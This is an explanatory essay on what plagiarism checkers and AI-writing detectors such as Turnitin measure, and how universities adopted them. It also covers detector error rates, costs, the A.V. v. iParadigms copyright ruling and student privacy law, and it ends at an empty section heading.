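# What universities' experience with plagiarism software teaches about relying on AI-writing detectors

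## What plagiarism checkers and AI detectors measure

Universities use two kinds of software to check whether students wrote the work they hand in. A plagiarism checker, also called text-matching software, compares a submitted text with a large store of other texts and shows the passages that match. An AI detector examines the text alone and estimates whether a system such as ChatGPT wrote some or all of it. Universities began using plagiarism checkers in the late 1990s. The first AI detector appeared in January 2023, according to CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, and dozens more have followed.

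Turnitin sells a plagiarism checker and an AI detector, and it shows the similarity percentage and the AI percentage in the same report. Universities have had about twenty-five years to get used to the similarity percentage. Whether the habits they formed with plagiarism checkers suit AI detectors depends on what each percentage measures.

### How a plagiarism checker finds a match

In *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (Traxler, 2009), a United States appeals court described how Turnitin works while ruling on a copyright suit that four high school students had brought against its owner. The software turns each paper into a digital code, or "fingerprint", and compares it with web content, databases of journal articles and earlier student papers. The teacher receives the result as a percentage and may then look further. When the students sued, about 7,000 institutions subscribed and submitted some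 125,000 papers a day.

Traxler left out the mathematics, but computer scientists have published it for similar systems. *Winnowing*, a 2003 paper by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, describes a method that later systems still follow. The software first strips out spaces, capitals and punctuation, which should not affect a match. Then it cuts the text into overlapping strings of a fixed length. The paper measures length in characters, but the idea is easier to see in words. With a string length of five words, the thirteen-word sentence "Attendance fell by a third in the first year after the fees rose" gives nine strings. The first is "attendance fell by a third", the second is "fell by a third in", and each later string starts one word further along.

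A fixed arithmetic rule then turns each string into a number, called a hash. The same string always gives the same number and different strings almost never share one, so the software can compare numbers instead of phrases. Storing every number for every document would take too much space, so the software slides a window along the sequence of numbers and keeps only the smallest in each window. A passage that appears in two documents yields the same kept numbers in both, wherever it sits. With strings of *k* words and windows of *w* numbers, the method is certain to catch any shared run of at least *k* + *w* − 1 words. The kept numbers are the document's fingerprint. The software stores them in an index which, as *FindMyText* (2026) describes it, lists the documents and positions where each number occurs. It checks a new essay by looking up the essay's numbers in that index.

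String length is a compromise, because short strings match stock phrases and long ones miss short borrowings. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) compared 757,000 scientific articles with one another using seven-word strings, and discarded common phrases as well. *Copy Caught*, a WNYC Studios radio segment, put Turnitin's figure at eight words or more. Thorough rewording defeats exact matching at any such length. In the sentence about attendance, replacing "fell" with "dropped" breaks two strings and leaves seven intact, but replacing every fifth word breaks them all. Exact matching also misses ideas taken without their words.

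The similarity score is the share of a submission that matches text in the checker's database. Suppose a student writes a 1,000-word essay that includes a 120-word passage from a journal article, in quotation marks and with a reference. If the article is in the database, the checker highlights all 120 words and gives a score of 12%. A classmate who pastes 80 words from a website without acknowledgement and writes the other 920 gets 8%. Both scores are correct, although the honest student's is higher.

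In one pair of examples from Turnitin's guide for instructors, a student who copied scores 20% for similarity and one who quoted carefully scores 22%. A study full of interview quotations scores 53%, above its institution's limit, and a student who submitted earlier drafts scores 100% against them. In another example, Eric hands in Jane's paper as his own and scores 25%. Jane submits it a few days later and scores 100% because Eric's copy is by then in the database, so the scores don't show who copied whom.

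Instructors can set the software to ignore quotations and bibliographies, which removes some of the matching text, but Victoria University of Wellington's *Understanding Turnitin* warns that the filter misses quotations in single quotation marks. The University of Reading shows its staff a 9% score made up entirely of matches of 1 to 3%, the kind of small matches that quotations and common phrases leave in a long assignment. Scholars also reuse text in their own articles. Citron and Ginsparg found that roughly 7% of articles labelled by their authors as reviews, theses, proceedings and the like shared at least half their word strings with other articles, compared with under 0.6% of the rest. They concluded that most of the reuse took place where the research community accepts it.

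### How an AI detector reaches its estimate

An AI detector has no store of originals to search, because a language model composes new text on each request. It has to work from the character of the prose. Early detectors measured how predictable the words were. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so one can run a finished essay through a model and record how probable each of the essay's actual words was. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number:

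$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of words and *p* is the probability of each word given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1 in 200 it is 200. Burstiness is how much perplexity varies across the text. The theory was that models write evenly predictable sentences while people mix plain ones with odd ones, so low perplexity and low burstiness together suggested that a machine wrote the text.

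GPTZero released its first detector, which was based on perplexity and burstiness, in January 2023. Half a million people used it within a week, according to Tian in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. The company stopped using both measures that autumn, according to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* Epoch AI, a research group, still described the product in terms of those measures in its 2026 comparison of detectors.

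People also write predictable prose. Pangram, which sells a competing detector, notes that perplexity detectors tend to label the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. The document appeared thousands of times in language models' training data, so each next word in it is highly probable. Legal drafting can be predictable for a different reason. Banerjee (2026), in *The Perplexity Trap*, observes that European patent law requires claims to be clear and concise, which pushes human drafters towards the low perplexity and burstiness of AI text. In a 2023 experiment described in Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Weixin Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of essays by non-native English speakers. Perplexity rose, and detectors flagged fewer of the essays even though AI had edited them. For current models, even the direction of the signal is "counter-intuitive", according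 to *Detecting the Machine* (2026).

Most commercial products now use a trained classifier. The developer collects many texts written by people and many written by AI, labels them, and adjusts a neural network until it separates the two groups. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) distinguishes this approach from perplexity methods, which do not need labelled texts. Turnitin's detector is a classifier. It drops headings, lists and references, gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1 that takes the surrounding text into account, and labels every sentence above a cut-off as AI. The AI score is the percentage of sentences with that label. If 20 of 50 evaluated sentences pass the cut-off, the report shows 40%. If 8 pass, the result is 16%, but the report shows only an asterisk, because Turnitin withholds figures from 1 to 19% to avoid false alarms. A score of 40% is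 therefore an estimate of how much of the evaluated text AI wrote, not the probability that the student used AI or cheated.

It is harder to establish what a classifier responds to than what a perplexity formula does. Turnitin says that nobody programmed its model to look for perplexity or burstiness, that many learned patterns act together, and that individual predictions "may not always be explainable" feature by feature. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers whose inner workings they could inspect. The classifiers did well on the text collections they were trained on and much worse on others, and the features that drove their decisions differed markedly between collections. They had learned the quirks of a particular collection more than any stable mark of machine authorship. Those classifiers used 30 hand-defined features,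 so the study suggests that large commercial networks could have the same problem but does not prove that they do.

A newer approach is to ask a general-purpose AI model to judge the text, without training it specially for the task. *Detecting the Machine* reported in March 2026 that earlier studies had consistently found this approach weaker than purpose-trained detectors. By November 2026, the strongest general-purpose models rarely mistook a fully human document for AI writing in the tests reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*.

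### A match and an inference

A plagiarism report shows an instructor which passages in an essay match another source. If the source is a web page or an article, the instructor, the student and a panel that knows nothing about how the software works can all compare it with the essay. Once they have done so, the software's reliability hardly matters. Whether two texts share a string is a matter of fact, and Schleimer and colleagues wrote that false positives "appear to be non-existent" in MOSS, their service for finding copied programming assignments.

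An AI report looks like a similarity report because it also highlights passages, but the highlighting shows only the detector's estimate for each sentence, not a match to a source. According to CELT, a similarity checker can point to another text, while an AI detector cannot verify its result outside its own statistics.

Better engineering can narrow this gap but not close it, as Schnell shows with an idealised case in which only three essays are possible. People write essay A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, while the AI writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. If a detector is given these exact figures and equal numbers of human and AI essays, its best policy is to call A human and C AI, and to guess on B. It will still be wrong a quarter of the time. In general, the lowest achievable error is half the overlap between the two distributions, so it is zero only if the AI cannot produce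 any text that a person might also write.

The overlap between human and AI writing can be small, and longer texts can provide more evidence. In Epoch AI's test, two of three detectors flagged none of 495 human passages. A good detector's result is therefore real evidence, but its strength depends entirely on how the detector has performed on other people's texts, and an accused student has no way to examine that evidence in the essay itself.

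### Why neither figure measures misconduct

Students may quote, and many courses let them use AI for some purposes. Schnell identifies four inferences between an AI score and a finding of guilt: that the text resembles machine writing, that a machine produced it, that this student used the machine, and that the use broke the rules. Each inference needs evidence that the previous one does not supply, and Schnell says a detector helps with only the first or, at most, the first two.

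AI detectors do not take course rules into account, so a score cannot show whether a student cheated. One student might have ChatGPT write a paragraph, while another drafts the paragraph and asks ChatGPT to tidy it. CELT points out that a detector score cannot distinguish these cases, though a course might forbid both or allow only the tidying. Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores spelling and grammar corrections made by Grammarly, a writing assistant, but will probably flag text from its paraphrasing feature. Whether that paraphrasing counts as cheating depends on the course rules. Plagiarism checkers have the same limitation. The University of Reading tells staff that Turnitin's similarity reports "do not detect plagiarism" and leaves that decision to academic judgement.

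### Counting the errors

An AI score is an inference, so a detector can wrongly flag human writing or fail to flag AI writing. Four terms help keep the calculations clear. The table shows how a hypothetical detector would classify 1,000 essays.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all submissions that are AI-written, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written essays that the detector fails to flag, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags, here 18 in 900, or 2%. People often mistake the false positive rate for the share of flags that are wrong. In this table, that share is 18 in 98, or about 18%, and it changes with the base rate.

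The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags an essay. Raising it means that the system flags fewer honest students and misses more AI-written work. Turnitin aims to keep its false positive rate under 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. The company says a paper it marks as 50% AI could contain as much as 65%. Universities set thresholds for similarity scores too, but an essay above one of those does contain the matching text, so any error lies in how someone interprets the match.

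### Three degrees of reliance

How much error a university can tolerate depends on what it does with a flag. In the mildest use, an instructor who sees a high score rereads the essay, looks up its references and perhaps talks to the student. If the flag was wrong, the result is some lost time and possibly an awkward conversation.

A university can also use the score to support other evidence, such as references to articles that do not exist or a student's inability to explain the argument. This works only if the other evidence is independent of the detector. An instructor who finds the prose suspiciously smooth may be reacting to the same regularity that raised the score, in which case counting both would count one observation twice.

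Universities rely on an AI detector most heavily when its score is the only evidence, so the finding depends entirely on the detector being right. Turnitin advises against this because its model may misidentify human writing. A plagiarism case that rests only on the software's report is different, since the report leads to the copied source and the panel can judge the source for itself.

A university can slide from the lightest use of these tools to the heaviest without deciding to. CELT warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more authoritative than it is, which affects even people who know the tool's limits. An instructor who opens an essay because of a 90% score starts reading with that number already in mind.

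## How universities adopted plagiarism checkers and then AI detectors

How heavily a university relies on a tool depends partly on how the tool was introduced. Plagiarism checkers spread over several years, through classroom trials, tenders and campus licences. Turnitin's AI detector reached thousands of institutions on one day, 4 April 2023, because the company switched it on inside a product they already used.

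### From a Berkeley classroom to a national contract

Turnitin grew out of a neurobiology course at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1994 a teaching assistant, John Barrie, set up websites where students posted term papers for their classmates to review, according to Vie's *Historicizing the Rise of Turnitin.com*. Rumours spread that the papers were turning up in other courses under other names. Barrie and eight colleagues wrote software to catch the copying, and in spring 1999 they ran it on the work of 320 students who knew they would be checked. It found unoriginal papers from 45 of them, or 14%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Online Firm Targets Term Paper Plagiarists*. The whole university had caught 48 plagiarists in 1995, according to The Irish Times' *Click click, you're caught*.

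Barrie himself later gave a much higher figure. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Plagiarism detection service Turnitin spreads to over 4,000 schools worldwide* (2005), he said he caught one in three students plagiarizing when he first used the program, again after a warning.

Barrie's company opened a checking site, Plagiarism.org, in April 1999 and Turnitin in January 2000. A professor could sign up without asking anyone, at $20 for a class of thirty. The company's sales argument relied on the fear that students would use the web to cheat. In *Digital plagiarism*, Barrie and Presti (2000) listed sites that supplied ready-made essays, including one that had received almost 1.6 million visits since 1996. (David Presti taught the Berkeley course, and both men declared that they had developed the service.) Their main figure on cheating came from a 1991 survey, in which 66% of nearly 16,000 American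 students admitted to having cheated at least once. Because the survey was taken before students had the web, it showed that cheating was already common but not that the web had made it worse.

By July 2001, five University of California campuses held trial licences, according to Salonga (2001) in *Internet service helps teachers detect incidents of plagiarism*. Plagiarism cases at the Davis campus had risen from 70 to 142 between 1994 and 2000. These figures had a similar weakness, because cases can rise when staff look harder as well as when students copy more.

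Britain made the decision about plagiarism software nationally. Jisc, which provides shared technology to British universities, announced trials in November 2000 but stressed that it had no proof plagiarism was increasing, according to Times Higher Education's *Tool to catch net copycats* (2000). David Woolls, who had written a British rival called Copycatch, complained that Jisc was paying to test only one product.

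Duggan's *The Plagiarism Advisory Service* describes the trials. One team reviewed five detection programs and surveyed 293 academics, half of whom thought plagiarism had increased in recent years. Another tried Turnitin at five institutions, starting with 25 departments. Students there were cautious but generally agreed to submit their work. They worried that the university would punish accidental plagiarism, and in one department they asked for more time spent explaining what plagiarism was. Users considered the 24-hour wait for reports a serious drawback.

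Jisc then invited bids and gave the detection contract to iParadigms, Turnitin's owner. In September 2002, Jisc opened an accompanying advisory service at Northumbria University. The National Union of Students said it would not support measures that eroded trust between lecturers and students, Times Higher Education reported in *Time runs out for net cheats* (2002).

Before signing anything, the British buyers had tried the product on real coursework and heard from some of the people it would affect. Their evidence that they needed it was weaker, and was largely lecturers' beliefs. Universities got the software free at first because Jisc paid for it. By 2013, 98% of UK institutions used it, and it had screened more than 5 million essays in 2012, fifty times as many as in 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Turnitin is turning up fewer cases of plagiarism* (2013).

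### Why universities kept renewing

In October 2005 Barrie reported 4,000 subscribing institutions, 50,000 papers a day and a renewal rate of 95%. Traxler's figures from only two years later were 7,000 institutions and 125,000 papers a day. By June 2025 more than 16,000 institutions held licences and the database contained 1.9 billion student papers, according to The Markup's *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025), an investigation with the news organisation CalMatters.

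The database helps explain the renewals. When a school chose to archive its students' work, later papers from any subscriber could be checked against it. A lecturer in Leeds could therefore catch an essay a student had borrowed from a friend in Cardiff, if both universities subscribed. A new rival could not offer that, and neither can a university that builds its own tool, as Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London observed in Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). Southampton has still decided to leave Turnitin when its contract ends after the 2026–27 academic year.

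Plagiarism checkers became even harder to give up once they were built into course systems, the websites where students collect readings and hand in work. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a photography professor at College of the Canyons, a community college near Los Angeles, tested Turnitin in 2004 before the campus adopted it. After a few years she had largely stopped using it, because she could paste a suspicious phrase into Google and show the student the result. Then the college paid to build Turnitin into its course system, where it scans every assignment by default. She started reading the reports again when they appeared beside the papers she was marking.

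Once lecturers also mark and comment inside the software, changing supplier means retraining them all. Coventry University gave this sort of dependence as its reason for renewing its Turnitin contract in August 2025. According to its official notice, *Turnitin Feedback Studio with Turnitin Originality* (2025), no other vendor offered the grading and feedback tools or was then integrated with its course system.

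Universities that cannot easily drop a tool have little power to negotiate its price. Turnitin first quoted the University of Glasgow a 67% increase for 2013–14 and settled for 31%, according to Times Higher Education's *Some turn away from Turnitin over price and reliability* (2014). Turnitin said that many universities had started on substantial discounts, and that its charges were based on student numbers while use had risen fivefold in five years. Both explanations may be right, since a low starting price brings in the users who later make the tool hard to drop.

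### Two weeks' notice

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 21 March 2023 Turnitin emailed subscribers to its announcements that AI detection would go live on 4 April. In a toolkit, Turnitin (2023) told administrators that the software would check every new submission automatically, with "no ability to turn off AI detection." Instructors and administrators would see the result, but students would not. Existing customers would pay nothing extra until January 2024, when the company planned to restrict the full feature to its more comprehensive licences.

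Universities gave different accounts of how much warning they had received about Turnitin's AI detector. Steven Williams, who managed the course system at the University of California, Los Angeles, had known since a February announcement. Vanderbilt University had less than 24 hours' notice, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). An e-mail sent only to a mailing list could easily have missed the staff who ran the software.

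Williams raised practical objections in Inside Higher Ed's *Turnitin's solution to AI cheating raises faculty concerns* (2023). His university's privacy, security and accessibility teams had no chance to review the feature as they would any other new service, yet instructors who saw it in the course system would assume it had been reviewed. He also thought that a free trial that ended in a paywall was an inappropriate way to create demand among instructors, which universities would then have to meet with bigger contracts.

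Turnitin launched its AI detector at the start of Britain's assessment period. McMahon and Hutt (2023), who led teaching and digital learning at the University of Manchester, told students the next day that Turnitin had not satisfactorily explained how the tool worked or how it had calculated its accuracy. Bournemouth University's *Turnitin's new AI writing detection capability* gave a further reason for refusing the tool, which was that staff would have received scores with no policy on what to do about them.

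In late March, Wonkhe's *It looks like you're trying to assess a student* warned that nobody would be able to opt out. UCISA, the membership body for technology in British education, then negotiated a temporary opt-out, according to Techzine, and Manchester reported that most UK universities had taken it.

American universities had no equivalent deal. Turnitin told Inside Higher Ed that it had made exceptions for "a select number of customers with unique needs or circumstances", but the University of Arizona was apparently not among them. Three weeks after the launch, Arizona's staff had found problems with the detector's accuracy and warned instructors not to treat its results as proof. They also had to tell instructors that every paper would still go through the detector, as University of Arizona's *Turnitin Adapts to AI* (2023) explained. British universities made much the same arguments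 as Arizona, but they had a body that could speak for all of them, and that probably mattered more than the quality of the arguments.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

In 2002 a public body chose a plagiarism checker for British universities, and each university decided whether to use it. In 2023 the supplier, Turnitin, turned on its AI detector itself, and universities could at most turn it off. At the University of British Columbia, a leadership group for learning technology did so on launch day with the provosts' support (UBC, 2023). The university could not put the feature through its normal vetting, and it noted that Turnitin based its claim of 98% confidence on tests with Turnitin's own collection of texts.

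Two weeks' notice would have mattered less for a plagiarism checker, because instructors can check its matches themselves. UBC's staff pointed out that they could not check a detector's results this way. Testing before adoption was therefore the main protection available, but there was not enough time for it.

Turnitin adjusted its AI detector after the launch. By 14 May 2023 the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions, according to Higher Ed Dive. It classed more than 80% of the text as AI-written in 3.5% of them, or about 1.3 million papers, and more than 20% of the text in 9.6%. The company found that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab". It raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, added an asterisk to scores under 20%, and changed how it treated the first and last sentences of a document, where false positives had been more common. Campus Technology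 also described a check on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT, which confirmed a false positive rate below 1% for documents scoring above 20%. The changes were sensible, but instructors had already been reading the uncorrected scores for six weeks.

Some universities kept the feature on deliberately. iTnews listed the University of Queensland and UNSW Sydney among the Australian adopters in *Australian universities' hits and misses detecting ChatGPT in assignments*. In Northern Ireland, a working group at Ulster University decided to proceed with caution because, according to the university's *Turnitin AI Detection*, nobody could test the tool at scale without enabling it. That is a real difficulty, but if the supplier allows it, a university can enable a feature for a trial group of departments, as Jisc's pilot sites had done with the plagiarism checker.

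Universities that consulted more widely tended to do so late. Baylor University in Texas consulted its Faculty Senate, a technology committee and its Honor Council, then let the free feature lapse in December 2023, according to Baylor's *Turnitin AI Expiration*.

### What the tools cost

The free period ended at different times for different customers. In the winter of 2023–24, while the California State University system was renegotiating its contract, Turnitin told the system's campuses that AI detection would become a paid add-on. San Francisco State lost the feature on 1 June 2024, according to *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability* (Alvarado, 2024).

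CalMatters and The Markup obtained purchase records from public colleges across California and found that the Cal State system paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, about 15% of its total Turnitin bill of more than $1.1 million. In a companion article on prices, The Markup (2025) reported that Turnitin offered a further 13% discount as part of the deal, and an official in the chancellor's office agreed to pay about $100,200 from her own budget to secure it. Sixteen more campuses gained the AI detector, at $3.12 per student. A community college district in Orange County was paying $3.57 per student for the same product.

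The investigation found more than $15 million in Turnitin purchases at 57 institutions. California has 149 public colleges and universities, and most of those that answered supplied only three to seven years of records, so the true total is higher. The Los Angeles Community College District paid $265,000 in 2025, and the University of California, Berkeley, where the software began, has a ten-year contract worth nearly $1.2 million.

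College of the Canyons released 21 years of receipts, which show how a small purchase grew. Brill-Wynkoop's licence cost $120 in 2004. The campus-wide licence cost less than $6,500 the following year and almost $47,000 in 2025, when it included AI detection. During that time, the college never faced a single large decision that would normally call for a fresh review.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies young people's use of technology, thought the $15 million would have done more good if spent on training teachers and giving students clearer rules. The records show what colleges paid, but not how many cases the software helped to resolve or how much marking time it saved, so they are not enough to tell whether this is true.

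### The case for buying

The most obvious reason universities buy detection software is scale. Berkeley offered more than 6,000 classes a year when Barrie ran his trial, and until then a suspicious lecturer had to type passages into a search engine one at a time. Turnitin (2026) reported that its detector had classed about 15% of essays since October 2025 as more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% at its 2023 launch. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, since the later figure comes from a newer version of the detector, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold increase.

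Buyers also justified the software on grounds of fairness. Hazel Pepperill, a computing lecturer at Oxford Brookes University, told Times Higher Education in 2000 that universities had a duty to their honest students to catch the cheats. Screening every paper also means that a university does not have to rely on hunches about whom to check. A case administrator at Berkeley gave the example of a C-level student who suddenly hands in a brilliant paper. That student may have cheated or may have worked hard, but universal screening at least subjects every paper to the same test.

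This argument is weaker for AI detectors, because an identical check for every student is fair only if it is about as accurate for all of them. The 2023 version could recognise text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was already on sale, and Wonkhe pointed out that students who paid for it might escape detection. Vanderbilt, which switched the detector off that August, cited evidence that such tools were more likely to flag people writing in a second language.

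In the months before Turnitin launched its AI detector, one of the questions that staff at Cal State Northridge heard most often was how to find out whether students had used AI, according to CSUN's *AI (Artificial Intelligence) Generated Text Detection Coming to TurnItIn April 4th* (2023). Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, said in the launch statement (Turnitin, 2023) that educators had called accurate detection their first priority. Caren had a commercial interest in saying so, but Northridge's account suggests that the demand was real.

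Once a tool is in place and scans by default, it is harder to tell how much demand there is for it. Administrators at the Cal State chancellor's office, Northridge and the Los Angeles district told CalMatters and The Markup that they did not use Turnitin in their own courses, though they defended the licences. California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo cancelled its contract in 2024, after spending $171,000 over four years, because too few of its teachers used the software to justify the cost.

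## Who may keep and use students' papers

A plagiarism checker needs a large store of papers, and the students who wrote them usually own the copyright. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Protecting Student Information*, students there keep the copyright while an outside company holds their work indefinitely. In 2007, four American high school students challenged this kind of arrangement in what became the main lawsuit over plagiarism software.

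### A.V. v. iParadigms

Two of the students attended McLean High School in Virginia and two attended Desert Vista High School in Arizona. Both schools subscribed to Turnitin, chose to have it archive their students' papers, and gave a zero to anyone who would not submit through it. The students' lawyer registered the copyright in each paper before it was submitted. Three of the students included a disclaimer objecting to the archiving, but Turnitin archived their work anyway. The fourth, A.V., uploaded a paper that was not for credit at his school, using a University of California, San Diego class password that the lawyer had found online. The students sued Turnitin's owner, iParadigms, for $900,000 over six papers, according to InformationWeek's *Students Sue Turnitin Anti-Plagiarism Service For Copyright Infringement*.

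iParadigms argued that archiving was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that lets people use a work for some purposes without the owner's consent. Judge Claude Hilton agreed in March 2008, as Trotter (2008) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Anti-Plagiarism Software*. Three appeal judges upheld him in April 2009. The law lists four factors for courts to weigh together, and Traxler, writing for the appeal court, took them in turn.

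The first factor is the purpose of the use. The students pointed out that iParadigms made money from their papers and stored them without adding anything. The judges replied that commercial use counts for less when the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. The students wrote their papers to express something, while Turnitin stored them to compare strings of characters. A use can be transformative without changing the words, so this factor favoured the company.

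The second factor is the nature of the work. Copyright protects creative and unpublished writing most strongly, and these papers included unpublished fiction and poetry. But no iParadigms employee had read them, the company had sent them only to the instructor, and the software did not use their creative content. The judges found no fault with Hilton's view that this factor favoured neither side. He had reached the same view on the third factor, the amount copied. Copying a whole work normally counts against the copier, but Turnitin kept each full paper only for comparison.

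The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. The students' most plausible argument was that nobody would buy an essay to hand in as their own if Turnitin already had a copy. The judges accepted that archiving might well hurt such sales, but the students had testified that they would never sell to cheats. In any case, copyright law protects authors against substitutes for their work, and Turnitin offered no substitute but only reduced demand, as a harsh review might. The students also feared that a magazine or college using Turnitin would mistake their own essays for plagiarism. The judges called this speculation because anyone familiar with the system would recognise an earlier submission by the same author, though this assumes that the reader checks carefully.

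Hilton had also ruled for the company on a second ground. To upload a paper, each student had to click "I Agree" to terms that they could not modify and that freed iParadigms from liability. According to the law firm Proskauer, Hilton rejected the students' three arguments against that contract. He found that their disclaimers could not change terms they had already accepted. The pressure on them came from their schools, which were entitled to choose how to police plagiarism, not from iParadigms. Being minors did not release them from the contract either, because they had kept its benefits, including their grades. The appeal judges declined to consider the contract, since fair use had already decided the case. Hilton's ruling on it therefore stands, but without the appeal court's endorsement.

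The company had also filed counterclaims against A.V. under federal and Virginia computer crime laws. Unaware that the San Diego password was on the web, it had feared a technical fault and assigned several employees to investigate for about a week. Hilton dismissed these claims for lack of economic damage. The appeal judges held that the cost of an investigation could count as damage and sent the claims back to him, without saying whether they should succeed. The two sides then settled and agreed to take no further legal action, as Hendry (2009) reported in *Students Reach Settlement in Turnitin Suit*.

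The judges did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate. The students offered evidence that paraphrasing defeated it and that it sometimes missed word-for-word copying, but the court held that a use can be transformative without achieving its purpose perfectly. The judges also did not decide whether a school may punish a student based on a Turnitin report, because nobody had accused these four students of anything. They left open whether Turnitin may send a full copy of one student's paper to another customer, because the students had no evidence that this had happened to their papers. The case therefore gives a university little support for using an AI detector, except on the question of storing papers.

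### Students who refused

Jesse Rosenfeld, a second-year student at McGill University, had already won a narrower dispute without going to court. In autumn 2003 McGill was running a trial of Turnitin with 1,400 students. Rosenfeld handed in paper copies instead of submitting through it, and his instructor failed him. He objected to having to prove his innocence before anyone had read his essay, and to helping a private company make a profit. According to *Anti-plagiarism service sparks fight* (Keller, 2004), the university offered to mark his work if he first wrote ten pages on research methods. He refused, and in January 2004 a senate committee ruled in his favour. *Student wins battle against plagiarism-detection requirement* (Grinberg, 2004) reported that his essays earned Bs and Cs.

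Barrie, Turnitin's founder, told Grinberg that the company's value lay in the digital fingerprints and not in the students' words. *McGill student penalized for not using internet plagiarism service*, published by the Canadian university teachers' association (CAUT), reports that Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called Barrie's claim of fair use "baloney" because nobody can run such a database without copying the papers. Five years later the American judges agreed with Burk that iParadigms had copied whole papers, but ruled that the copying was fair use.

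The committee's ruling covered only Rosenfeld, and McGill still had no general policy. In March 2004 its senate debated a draft while several dozen students stood at the back with placards. The draft would have let students prove their originality in some other way. Professor Sam Noumoff objected that anyone who used this option would look guilty, and compared it to the right to silence in the US Constitution, according to McGill Reporter's *Senate report* (2004). The senate sent the draft back to committee.

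McGill University's senate passed a revised *Policy on Text-Matching Software* in December 2004. It required instructors to tell students in writing about the software while they could still drop the course, and to offer at least two other ways to show that the work was original, such as handing in drafts or an annotated bibliography, or answering questions about it in person. Choosing one of these could not affect the grade. The alternatives applied only to routine screening. A disciplinary officer with reasonable cause to suspect an essay could run the suspicious passages through the software whatever the student preferred.

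Noumoff's objection still has some merit, but McGill's alternatives can replace AI detectors at least as well as they can replace plagiarism checkers. Drafts and an oral examination can help show if the student wrote the essay, whether the suspected source is a website or ChatGPT.

Other universities had different policies. Toronto let students refuse if they supplied rough drafts and an annotated bibliography. Ryerson, also in Toronto, had no plan for students who refused, according to Press's *Rye won't turn away from Turnitin*. The University of Calgary rejected the service, partly because of concerns about students' intellectual property. Berkeley, where Barrie had started, also rejected it at first but later signed its ten-year contract.

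### What American privacy law adds

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars American institutions from releasing identifiable student records without written consent. In May 2007 a memorandum from Michigan State University's provost's office quoted a statement on Turnitin by the US Department of Education office that administers the law. The office said that an instructor could not send Turnitin a paper with a student's name on it without the student's written consent, and that a university could not require students to waive that protection to take a class. It suggested replacing the names on papers with codes.

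By October 2008 the same office had said that a university could require students to put their papers through a checker themselves before handing them in (Nontraditional Students Report, *Using plagiarism service does not violate students' rights*, 2008). *Using a plagiarism service does not violate students' rights* (Campus Legal Advisor, 2009) explains that such papers were not education records. Michigan State's memorandum helps explain why, since a paper becomes a record once a teacher has collected it. The same essay's protection can therefore depend on who uploads it.

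In December 2008 the U.S. Department of Education set out when an institution may treat an outside firm as a "school official" and share student records with it without consent (Federal Register, 2008). The firm must do work that the institution would otherwise give to employees. The institution must directly control how the firm uses and keeps the records, and the firm may use them only for the purpose for which it received them. The institution's annual notice to students must also cover such firms. The department recommended putting these duties in a written contract.

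Turnitin says it acts as a school official. AACRAO, the American registrars' association, took a different view in *Ask Professor FERPA*. It said plagiarism services keep papers for their own purposes and not on the institution's behalf, so universities must remove anything that identifies the student before submitting papers. Each description could be true of some contracts, because the test is whether the university really controls what happens to the papers.

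Privacy law also complicates Hilton's view of the click-through agreement. According to JD Supra's *U.S. Department of Education Guidance*, the department found in 2017 that a charter school had broken FERPA by requiring parents to accept a supplier's terms before their child could enrol. Those terms gave the supplier broad rights over the child's information. A school may therefore be at fault for requiring students to accept a company's terms, even if the agreement binds them.

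### Pasting an essay into an outside detector

An instructor who pastes a student's essay into a free online AI detector is in a weaker legal position than one who uses the university's own tool. The essay became a record when the instructor collected it, and the university has no contract controlling what the detector's owner does with it. Deleting the student's name helps, but details such as a family illness may still identify the writer, and the student still owns the copyright.

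Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* warns instructors of the privacy risk of detectors that the university has not reviewed. In Minnesota, St. Cloud State University's *Can faculty upload student coursework to generative AI tools* forbids staff from uploading coursework to AI tools, even after removing personal details, and advises them to expect an AI service to own whatever they give it.

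Storing essays is also less necessary for AI detection than for plagiarism checking. A plagiarism checker stores papers to compare them with later ones, the purpose the judges found transformative in 2009, but an AI detector doesn't need the essay once it has produced a score. The university can keep its own copy for any appeal. Keeping the text mainly benefits the supplier, which can use it to train or improve its products.

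The 2009 judges did not consider training a detector on students' papers. A supplier could argue that training serves the same purpose as archiving, which is to catch cheating, but a detector learns from how students write, so it is harder to call the use unrelated to their expression. The market argument may also be stronger now that AI companies want text to train on. Lancaster, who thought Turnitin was handling permissions properly, told Times Higher Education that universities and students were arguably failing to recognise the value of their data.

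### Turnitin's postponed terms

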